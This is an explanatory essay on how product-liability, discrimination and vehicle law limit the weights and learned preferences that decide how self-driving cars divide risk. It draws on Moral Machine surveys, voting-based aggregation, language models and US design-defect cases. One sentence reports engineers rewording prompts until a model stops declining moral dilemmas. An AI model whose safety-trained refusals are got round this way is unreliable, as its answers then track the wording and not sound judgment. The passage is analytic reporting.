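# How liability and discrimination law limit the value choices built into autonomous systems

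## What a value setting is and which laws can reach it

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person approving each step. Some of their actions shift risk or benefit from one person to another. A self-driving car divides the risk of a crash between its passengers and the people around it, and a program that ranks patients for a donor organ divides the chance of survival among them. Engineers decide how to divide these risks and benefits before the system is used. Some designers propose basing these decisions on public surveys or adapting them to local culture, but the law limits how far they can do so.

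A car is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps out too close for braking to help. If the car keeps straight on, it hits the pedestrian. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and endangers its passenger. This is an unavoidable-harm situation, meaning that every available action puts someone at risk of serious harm. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports surveys of Americans about starker cases, in which deaths were certain. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, and in another of the surveys 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

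Software that ranks every possible path by a single score will choose one in an emergency whether or not anyone thought about emergencies. Bonnefon and his co-authors therefore probably overstate the need for a special rule when they argue that programmers must write decision rules for such cases even if they never arise. With or without such a rule, the car contains a value setting, which is a rule, weight or learned function that determines how a system trades one person's risk or benefit against another's.

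### Where the choice sits in the software

A self-driving car's planner selects its path. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published the code for a planner whose value settings are unusually easy to see. At each time step, it generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four validity classes, gives each path in the best available class a penalty score, and sends the path with the lowest score to the controls.

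A value setting can enter this process as a fixed rule. The Munich planner has a maximum acceptable risk, and it may take a path above that limit only when no path below it exists. In one published illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them no matter how much time it would save by passing.

More often the setting is a weight in the cost function. A simple version looks like this:

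C(u) = Σᵢ pᵢ(u) × Hᵢ(u) × wᵢ

Here u is one candidate path and C(u) is its cost. Σᵢ means adding up over every person i whom the path could endanger. pᵢ(u) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the path leads to a collision involving that person, and Hᵢ(u) is the severity of the harm they would then suffer, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. The weight wᵢ sets how much that person's risk counts. If every weight is 1, the cost is the total expected harm.

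An example with invented numbers shows how the weight affects the car's choice in the opening emergency. Suppose that going straight gives an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a severity of 0.5, so the expected harm is 0.40. Swerving makes a crash certain, but the seat belt and airbag limit the severity for the passenger to 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.20. With equal weights, the car swerves. If the passenger's weight is more than twice the pedestrian's, the car goes straight and endangers the pedestrian. The weight alone makes the car protect the passenger, without an explicit instruction in the code.

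The severity term needs a harm model, the part of a planner that estimates how badly a person would be hurt in a given collision. Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted their model to US crash records. It uses the speeds and masses of both parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle struck, and it treats people inside vehicles separately from people on foot or on bicycles. It deliberately leaves out age and gender. When an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the model's formula assigns 96% of the change in speed to the pedestrian and 4% to the car, so a planner with equal weights will still tend to steer danger away from people on foot.

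The full cost function in Geisslinger and colleagues has more parts than the simple sum. One term measures average risk across all road users, another measures how unequal the risks are, and a third measures only the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A further term subtracts part of the risk to a road user who is responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. This works much like a personal weight below 1, although the designers never discount the person's whole risk. The designers weighted the principles equally in their tests. They leave the final values to "a social consensus" and accept that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones.

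The remaining possibility is a learned preference, which is a value setting fitted to people's answers or choices instead of written by a designer. A car that has learned to drive has not necessarily learned its value setting. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving agent by trial and error on recorded traffic, but they wrote its value setting themselves, as a risk score that combines collision probability with severity of harm and a limit on how much of that risk the agent may accumulate.

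Human judgment shapes training more directly in work built on a data set from Waymo, the robotaxi company. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained raters scored possible paths through rare and difficult scenes. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety, legality or reaction-time fault and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may take off more when faults pile up. One team then trained its model by rewarding paths close to the highly rated ones, and the model outscored the other entries that the paper discusses. The scale is itself a value setting. Under the basic deductions, a path that brakes needlessly and is also inefficient loses as many points as a path with a safety fault. The preference is only partly learned from the raters' judgments, because Waymo's staff wrote the scoring rules.

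The method is still in use. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), a paper on driving models that combine vision, language and action, compares planners by the same Waymo score. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner learns from comparisons between better and worse paths, but the reward behind those comparisons has four preset weights that balance driving style against safety. Learning tends to move the designer's choice somewhere less visible, which makes it harder for a court or regulator to find.

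### The same weights in ordinary driving

The planner applies the weights in its cost function throughout every trip. The weights that would determine how the car responds in an emergency also set its speed near a crossing and the gap it leaves beside a bicycle. They therefore matter even though dramatic dilemmas are rare. Critics have long used that rarity to dismiss the subject, and Bonnefon and colleagues concede that some of their own scenarios may be "exceedingly rare".

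Lane position is the clearest example of a value setting. *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, a Behavioral Scientist article by a co-creator of the Moral Machine, an online survey of crash dilemmas, describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Each inch toward the cyclist moves a little risk from the passenger to the cyclist. No single pass is likely to hurt anyone, but over millions of miles, the deaths involving one model of car might be 80% cyclists and 20% its own passengers, while another model shows the reverse. These figures are hypothetical, but the difference would come from a setting that no one could detect by watching either car for an afternoon.

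Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, describe a crosswalk with poor visibility. Slowing down protects a pedestrian who may or may not be there, but delays everyone behind. A manufacturer makes this judgment once for all its vehicles, while human drivers make it case by case. The researchers also presented 18 specialists with the case of a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, an empty oncoming lane and a passenger late for a meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and willing to weigh efficiency and comfort. Even overtaking a cyclist therefore requires a ranking of values that the traffic code does not fully supply.

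In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 scenarios of merging, turning and motorway driving with three versions of a planner. The first minimised only the car's own risk, the second minimised only other people's, and the third gave the two equal weight. At a T-junction, the first version turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. Compared with the first version, the third raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The second version produced the highest total risk because it put the car in so much more danger.

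Geisslinger's team found a similar pattern in 2,000 scenarios. Compared with a selfish planner, their planner left the car's own highest risks about the same and lowered the highest risks to others, especially cyclists and pedestrians. The advantage for cyclists and pedestrians largely disappeared in the crashes that occurred in the simulation, which the team attributes to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents. In both studies the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the percentages are better evidence that weights matter than of how much they would matter on a real street.

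A crash in California shows how a routine setting can become a legal question. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the US crash investigation agency's preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. Waymo used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at roughly 14 miles an hour.

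That defence concerns what happened after the child appeared. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also examining the car's behaviour before then. *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation, raises the issue of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. How slowly a car should pass a parked SUV that might be hiding a child depends on how the risk to the child is weighed against a few seconds of delay.

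### Three kinds of law

Whether a person or the system is driving affects which law applies. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, defines six levels, from no automation at level 0 to full automation at level 5. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, at level 2 the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, while at levels 3 to 5 the system performs the whole driving task whenever it is engaged.

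Liability law acts after someone is hurt, when the injured person sues and a court can order the maker of a defective product to pay damages. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan that makes the maker liable for resulting injury. It is present in every unit, unlike a manufacturing defect such as a cracked brake line in one car. A weight in a cost function is the same in every car that runs the same software, so a claimant who challenges the weight will normally allege a design defect and have to connect it to the injury. An award of damages does not in itself forbid the setting, so a manufacturer can keep it and pay damages for later injuries.

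Discrimination law covers both the reasons for a decision and its effects. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, disability or age, on which a given law forbids unequal treatment. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of such a trait. A planner that gave people over 70 a weight of 0.8 would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more without sufficient justification. Suppose a planner discounts the risk to anyone who crosses away from a marked crossing, and one ethnic group lives mostly in districts where the city has painted few crossings. The code doesn't refer to ethnicity, but the extra danger falls mainly on that group, so the maker would have to justify the discount. These rules apply only where a statute covers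 the activity in question, so a law about hiring would not apply to a collision.

Vehicle regulation sets conditions that a car must meet before its maker can sell it or an operator can put it on the road. Much of it never mentions values, but Geisslinger and his co-authors point out that a speed limit or a minimum following distance already reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for moving traffic. Some rules address values more directly. A 2021 German statute, for example, bars a self-driving car from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, stress that the statute can be understood only together with product-safety, consumer, data-protection and non-discrimination law.

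Regulators can also act after a sale. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school-bus safety rules, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

These laws would treat the planner with the 0.8 weight for people over 70 differently. Liability law would not apply until the car injured someone, and the dispute would then be about whether the design was defective. A discrimination statute that covered the car could prohibit the weight simply because it is based on age, even if it had never changed the car's course. Under a rule like Germany's, the car should not receive approval in the first place.

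### Override and preemption

An override is a legal rule that displaces a learned preference, regardless of how the public answered. If most respondents would spare a child before a pensioner but a statute forbids ranking by age, the age weight must be removed from the car. An override differs from federal preemption, the US doctrine by which federal law displaces conflicting state law, including state injury claims.

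Preemption can defeat a claim over a learned preference without changing the preference. For example, a federal standard might expressly allow manufacturers to give passengers a weight of 3. If a pedestrian's family sued under state law over a car built that way, a court that found that the claim conflicted with the standard would dismiss the claim, and the weight would stay in the software.

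## How survey answers become weights in a machine

Engineers need a record of people's choices to build a learned preference. The largest record of choices about car crashes comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Some of the same researchers used the data to build a rule that a car could apply.

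### What the Moral Machine measured

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The visitor sees what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves, then clicks on the outcome they prefer. In each outcome, one group of up to five characters dies and the other survives. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

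The researchers tested nine attributes. Six describe the groups: human or pet, more or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or "large", and high or low social status. The site varied the other three at random in every dilemma: whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether saving them required a swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six group attributes and one that was completely random. The published result for social status compares only executives and homeless people.

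The team measured each attribute by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is the share of cases in which the younger group survived minus the share in which the older group did. The site shuffled the other features, so they roughly balance out over millions of answers and the remaining difference reflects age. The age effect was 0.49, and since one group always survives, visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

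Age is the only one of the nine effects that the article states as a number, and charts show the rest. Visitors had stronger preferences only for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives. After age came lawfulness and social status, then fitness and sex. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. The charts of individual countries give a rough sense of scale:

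- more lives over fewer: about 0.4 to 0.6;
- young over old: about 0.4 to 0.6;
- high over low status: about 0.2 to 0.5;
- lawful over unlawful pedestrians: about 0.1 to 0.4;
- women over men: about 0 to 0.3.

The age result conflicts with Rule 9 of a German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines, which rejects any distinction by personal features such as age. Among the 492,921 people who also filled in a demographic survey, older and younger respondents both preferred to spare the young, so the result does not come only from young visitors favouring their own group. None of the six characteristics in that survey, which included sex, income and religious views, split respondents into groups with opposite preferences on any attribute.

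### Three clusters of countries

Awad and his co-authors then calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

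The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters favoured lawful pedestrians to about the same moderate degree.

Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured the executive over the homeless person more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41. An engineer who fitted a status weight to each country's answers would therefore tend to give poor people the least protection where incomes are most unequal.

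The sample has serious limits because visitors chose to take part, and most of those who described themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the team reweighted the US answers to match official population data on sex, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for other traits that lead people to visit a website about crashes. The national samples were also uneven, ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents among the countries analyzed.

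In the dilemmas, every death is certain and the car identifies every character perfectly, whereas engineers have to design a real planner around collision probabilities and a harm model that may be wrong. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what a society wants.

### From answers to a decision rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a working four-step decision system built from 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people.

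1. **Collect comparisons.** Each person chooses between pairs of outcomes. The software describes an outcome with 23 features, which include the number of characters of each type, whether they are passengers and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Fit a model to each person.** The model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to score an outcome. It assumes that people usually, though not always, choose the outcome with the higher score.
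3. **Average the weights.** The software adds together everyone's weights and divides by the number of people. It does this in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. **Choose.** In the emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The second step uses this formula:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

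Here x and z are the lists of features for the two outcomes, β is the person's list of weights, and β · (x − z) is the difference between the two scores. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The software searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

In this invented example, three respondents each judge ten dilemmas in which the car can save either one child or one elderly person, with everything else equal. Running the formula backwards turns each respondent's share of answers favoring the child into an age weight.

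| Respondent | Times the child was spared | Age weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 1.28 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 0.52 |
| Chloe | 5 of 10 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 |

Suppose other dilemmas produced an average weight of 0.40 for each life saved. Saving an elderly person then scores 0.40, and saving a child scores 1.00. The car will save one child over two elderly people (0.80 in total), but three elderly people (1.20) over one child.

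The last step also makes the preference more absolute than it was in the answers. The three respondents spared the child in 21 of 30 cases (70%). A car with their average weights spares the child every time it faces the same choice, and Chloe's even split has no visible effect on its choices.

### What the guarantees cover

Noothigattu and his co-authors proved that the outcome with the highest average score would also win, or at least tie, under any voting rule that counts all voters equally, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designer does not have to choose among them. The researchers also proved that under two common rules, Borda count and Copeland, removing options other than the winner does not change the result.

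These proofs apply to the voters as the averaged model represents them. To check how much the averaging distorts the outcome, the team compared the system's choices with simulated elections among the individual models. They matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The test could not show whether the individual models were right, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted in those cases.

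The individual models may be unreliable because each person gave only about 14 answers on average, very few for fitting 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per person led to the correct winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people, and cite later work that improved predictions by letting the models share information. Random errors may well cancel, but a bias that most visitors share will remain in the average.

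Averaging also affects who wins a disagreement. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a population with one majority and one minority, each with its own weights. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases. Under their formulas, a 20% minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all possible cases wins about 16% of the disputes. If the groups disagree on five cases in six, the minority wins about 6%.

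Strategic answers make this worse. Both groups can exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them, and sometimes neither settles on a best answer. Whenever both do settle, the majority wins every dispute. Feffer's model assumes everyone within a group agrees, which is never true of a real population, but the researchers argue that the problem persists when views within a group vary.

The voting system's designers intended the car to consult the average weights only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and no legal constraint had settled the choice. They also asked whether gender and profession should count at all in deciding who lives. A statute that forbids age weights would therefore fit their design, but engineers would have to enforce it before the fourth step.

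### Tuning the weights to a country

Some designers would fit a separate set of weights for each country. In the example above, suppose that three respondents in a second country spare the child seven, six and five times out of ten. Their age weights are 0.52, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.26. If each life still adds 0.40, saving a child scores 0.66, while saving two elderly people still scores 0.80. Changing only the age weight therefore makes a car tuned to the second country save the two elderly people, where a car tuned to the first would save the child.

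Real national differences could have the same effect. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses Moral Machine scores that place 117 countries on a scale from 0 (weakest preference) to 1 (strongest). On saving more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. A low score means that people there favoured the larger group less strongly than people elsewhere, not that they preferred to save fewer lives. Every country in the ranking also favoured the young overall. Tuning a car to a country in the Eastern cluster, where that preference was much weaker, would therefore tend to reduce the car's age weight without removing it. A legal ban on age weights would affect every national version of the car.

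None of these numbers can go straight into the cost function of a planner like Geisslinger's, because a preference that many people share is not necessarily a strong one. Noothigattu and his co-authors make this point about a parallel project that derived weights for kidney patients from a survey. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. To turn an age effect of 0.49 into a weight on a pedestrian's risk, an engineer has to choose a conversion that the public has not voted on.

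### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this omission had produced the preferences it recorded. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a simpler survey. One version forced people to choose which group the car should kill, and the other added the option of treating both groups equally.

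The version of the survey that forced people to choose closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results. In that version, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When people could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

People may have chosen the third option because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people differed in sex, fitness or social status. Lawfulness was the main exception, as 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans said they would rather allow a car on the road that ignored personal features than one that used them.

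Awad and colleagues answered Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. They argued that the wording still mattered, because the less attractive version of the third option lowered its support by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. They suggested that this option could be described just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also pointed out that a Moral Machine visitor who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it when answering. If millions had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero.

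The reply also included new data. After finishing a session, visitors could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, most answers still favoured the young and the lawful. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The one clear reversal was on social status, where visitors had favoured executives in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider.

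| Attribute | Forced choice | Equal treatment offered | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% chose equality | Leaned towards the young |
| Sex | Weak preference for women | 93% to 98% chose equality | Equality most common |
| Social status | Preference for executives | 85% chose equality in the second study | Equality most common |
| Lawfulness | Moderate preference for the lawful | 53% favoured the lawful in the second study | Leaned towards the lawful |

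The slider evidence also has a weakness, because each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier answers, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. The team found the same pattern among users who had moved the relevant slider, but these were still volunteers who had just made 13 forced choices. Bigman and Gray's main samples were much closer to the general population of two countries.

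When people can ask for equality, both methods find little support for weights based on sex, fitness or social status. Their results differ on age, the trait with the largest effect in the original experiment. A designer could therefore justify a large age weight or none, depending on which set of answers they used.

The choice of attributes matters too. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but few would conclude that people want racist cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice, which the Moral Machine's designers made before anyone took the survey.

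### Language models as a source of weights

A designer could also skip the survey and ask a language model how to weigh the people at risk. Because the model is trained on a great deal of human writing, it may reproduce human preferences that no one deliberately put into it. Researchers have been testing this with Moral Machine dilemmas since *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023).

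Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations. He calculated the same nine effects for every model and measured how far they were from the human results. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human results, especially small ones.

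Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human moral preferences. The human results he compares models with favor the young, women, the fit and people of high status, so a model that matched them perfectly would discriminate by age, sex, fitness and status. But his distance measure combines nine effects in one number, so a large model could have come closer to the human results mainly by favoring humans over pets.

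Ng and Kasneci tested age and status separately by asking four models from 2024 and early 2025 whom a robot should help first, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In one case, the robot had a single respirator for two students, one younger and one older, after a laboratory accident. In another, it could give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. Across 57,600 decisions, the models were partly sensitive to age and status but reflected the differences between countries poorly. They matched those differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese.

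*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) found no significant inequality between languages among 19 models, most of which did not closely match human answers. The two results are compatible because the earlier test measured how close a model's answers were to human ones, while Ng and Kasneci tested whether a model ranked countries in the right order.

Ng and Kasneci see a failure to follow national preferences as a risk, because it could impose one culture's priorities on another. But respondents in every ranked country favoured high status to some degree. A robot that followed their benchmark would put an executive ahead of a homeless patient more readily in some countries than in others. The researchers recommend such audits "alongside rights-based constraints", which would have to rule out some of the preferences the audit measures.

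A model is harder to use as a source of weights when it refuses to answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that, in early tests, models often declined to answer moral dilemmas because of their safety training. If an engineer rewrites the prompt until the model answers, the preference it gives may depend on the new wording.

Other researchers now adjust models' answers to fit national values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this without changing the model. For each country, the researchers write four persona prompts based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. Three personas represent younger, middle-aged and older residents, and the fourth represents the whole country. The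 software measures how strongly the model favours each option under each persona and moves its answer towards the average across personas. It makes a further adjustment only to the extent that two separate calculations agree.

Several personas are used because a single one would have too much influence on the model's moral choices. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) found that a persona's characteristics change a model's moral choices far more than the same characteristics change those of real people.

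Across 20 countries, the method brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to the national Moral Machine results, and the smallest model 3% closer. The Moral Machine results include each country's preference for the young over the old, but the improvement is an average across attributes, so the age weight may not have improved in every country. The method doesn't need answers to crash dilemmas from the country being modeled. A carmaker could use it to give its cars a national age weight without an engineer writing that weight or anyone in the country being asked about it.

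## How design-defect tests judge a value setting

A carmaker may take the weight its software gives to a person's age from a survey, a language model or its own engineers. Product liability law treats these sources alike because the weight is part of the car's design, and the manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective design causes. In the United States, state law determines what counts as defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a feasible alternative would have reduced risk by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

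### The tests in US law

California uses both tests, following the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. Co-workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber seriously injured him. His experts testified that the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (mechanical arms that steady a machine). The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would make the loader more dangerous because an operator could not get out quickly.

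The jury sided with the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told jurors to look for a design that was "unreasonably dangerous", which set the bar too high for the injured person. It then described two independent ways to win. A claimant can prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant can prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. In weighing these, a jury may consider:

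- how grave the danger is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer design is mechanically feasible;
- what the safer design would cost;
- what disadvantages it would bring for the product and the consumer.

The judges put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it has the technical knowledge. This helps anyone challenging a value setting. A pedestrian's family would have to connect the crash to the car's choice of path, but the company would have to justify the weights behind that choice.

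Most states require more from the claimant. Their rule resembles section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement binds only the courts that adopt it. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, report that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof of such an alternative. Their count deserves some caution because they drafted section 2(b) and were defending it. They acknowledge that a few states still rely on consumer expectations alone.

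Twerski and Henderson based the rule on Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A company is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

Proving an alternative design is usually expensive. The claimant may need an engineer to show how the manufacturer could have moved a fuel tank or strengthened a roof. A weight written into the program is easier to challenge, because the alternative is the same program with a different number. An expert can replay the recorded emergency with the weight given to the passenger reduced from 3 to 1 and see whether the car takes the other path. A learned function is harder to challenge, since changing one preference may mean retraining the model, and the retrained car may drive differently in ways unrelated to the crash.

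Twerski and Henderson distinguish marginal analysis, which compares a product with a safer version of the same product, from aggregate analysis, which weighs the benefits of a whole category of products against its dangers. American courts use marginal analysis, so a company cannot defend a passenger weight of 3 merely by showing that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, if the same cars with a weight of 1 would kill fewer still. The overall record may still impress juries, and Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, list its influence among the main unknowns in these cases.

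### Passengers and pedestrians expect different things

Pedestrians can sue even though they did not buy the car. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the Supreme Court of California extended strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to cover injuries to bystanders, even though the manufacturer had never promised them anything about safety. The court in *Shepard v. Superior Court* later quoted the *Elmore* court's reason, that such injuries are "a perfectly foreseeable risk of the maker's enterprise".

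Lawsuits of this kind may become more common. Marchant and Lindor point out that after a conventional crash, an injured person usually sues the maker of their own vehicle for failing to protect them. A setting that favours passengers gives the strongest grievance to someone outside the car. Marchant and Lindor expect the carmaker to be the usual defendant, because it is responsible for the finished product and has the money to pay. The programmer or the supplier of a part is likely to be sued only if its own work was clearly defective.

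The consumer-expectation test is hard to apply to a pedestrian's claim. The ordinary consumer of a car is its buyer or passenger, who may well expect it to put the people inside first. A pedestrian expects the car not to give her life less weight because she is outside it. In the emergency with the pedestrian and the concrete barrier, a passenger-favouring car drives straight on and hits the pedestrian, while an equal-weight car swerves into the barrier and injures the passenger. If a jury judged each car by the injured person's expectations, both designs could be defective, and the manufacturer would have no lawful setting to choose.

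Many people have no clear expectation about such an emergency. The Supreme Court of California accepted in *Barker* that a consumer often "would have no idea how safe the product could be made". In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it confined the consumer-expectation test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience of the product. Those cases might include a car that ignores a red light, but they do not include how a cost function weighs one person's risk against another's.

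Twerski and Henderson would limit the consumer-expectations test to products that malfunction, such as a brake that fails. They argue that when a product works as its designers intended and still hurts someone, asking jurors about disappointed expectations leaves liability to "the jury's whim". Marchant and Lindor also found that the test was losing favour in many states and was poorly suited to technical evidence. A car that steers according to its value setting has not malfunctioned, so most claims over these settings will probably depend on the risk-utility test.

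### Three settings compared

Software that minimises total harm should do well under a test that compares risks and benefits. Some lawyers think the public will want such software anyway. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, discusses crash-optimization algorithms, his term for the methods a self-driving car uses to determine who or what to hit. He rejects the idea that a car could avoid the choice by shutting down, since the crash would still happen and would probably be worse. He writes that society will want the car to minimise harm "regardless of who is at fault". By that standard, the Munich planner's discount for road users who cause a danger is hard to defend, because it can increase total harm to spare people who followed the rules.

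The following example uses invented numbers to show how the risk-utility test would treat three settings. A manufacturer's cars will meet 1,000 unavoidable-harm situations over their working lives. In 900 of them, the car can go straight and expose an adult pedestrian to a 10% risk of death, or swerve and expose an adult passenger to a 4% risk. In the other 100, the passengers are safe, but the car must head towards one of two pedestrians, aged 10 and 70, and expose that person to a 10% risk of death. The child is straight ahead in half of these cases.

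The passenger-favouring setting gives passengers a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. The weighted risk of swerving is then 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, more than the 0.10 for going straight, so the car goes straight and endangers the pedestrian. With equal weights, the weighted risk of swerving is 0.04, so the car swerves. When the risks to the child and the 70-year-old are equal, both settings produce a tie and the car stays on course. The third setting also weights adults equally but gives children a weight of 1.5, so here the car always heads towards the older person.

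To count life-years, assume that the adults in the first group would each have lived another 40 years, the child another 70 and the 70-year-old another 15.

| Setting | Passenger deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger-favouring | 0 | 100 | 100 | 4,025 |
| Equal-weight | 36 | 10 | 46 | 1,865 |
| Equal-weight with a preference for the young | 36 | 10 | 46 | 1,590 |

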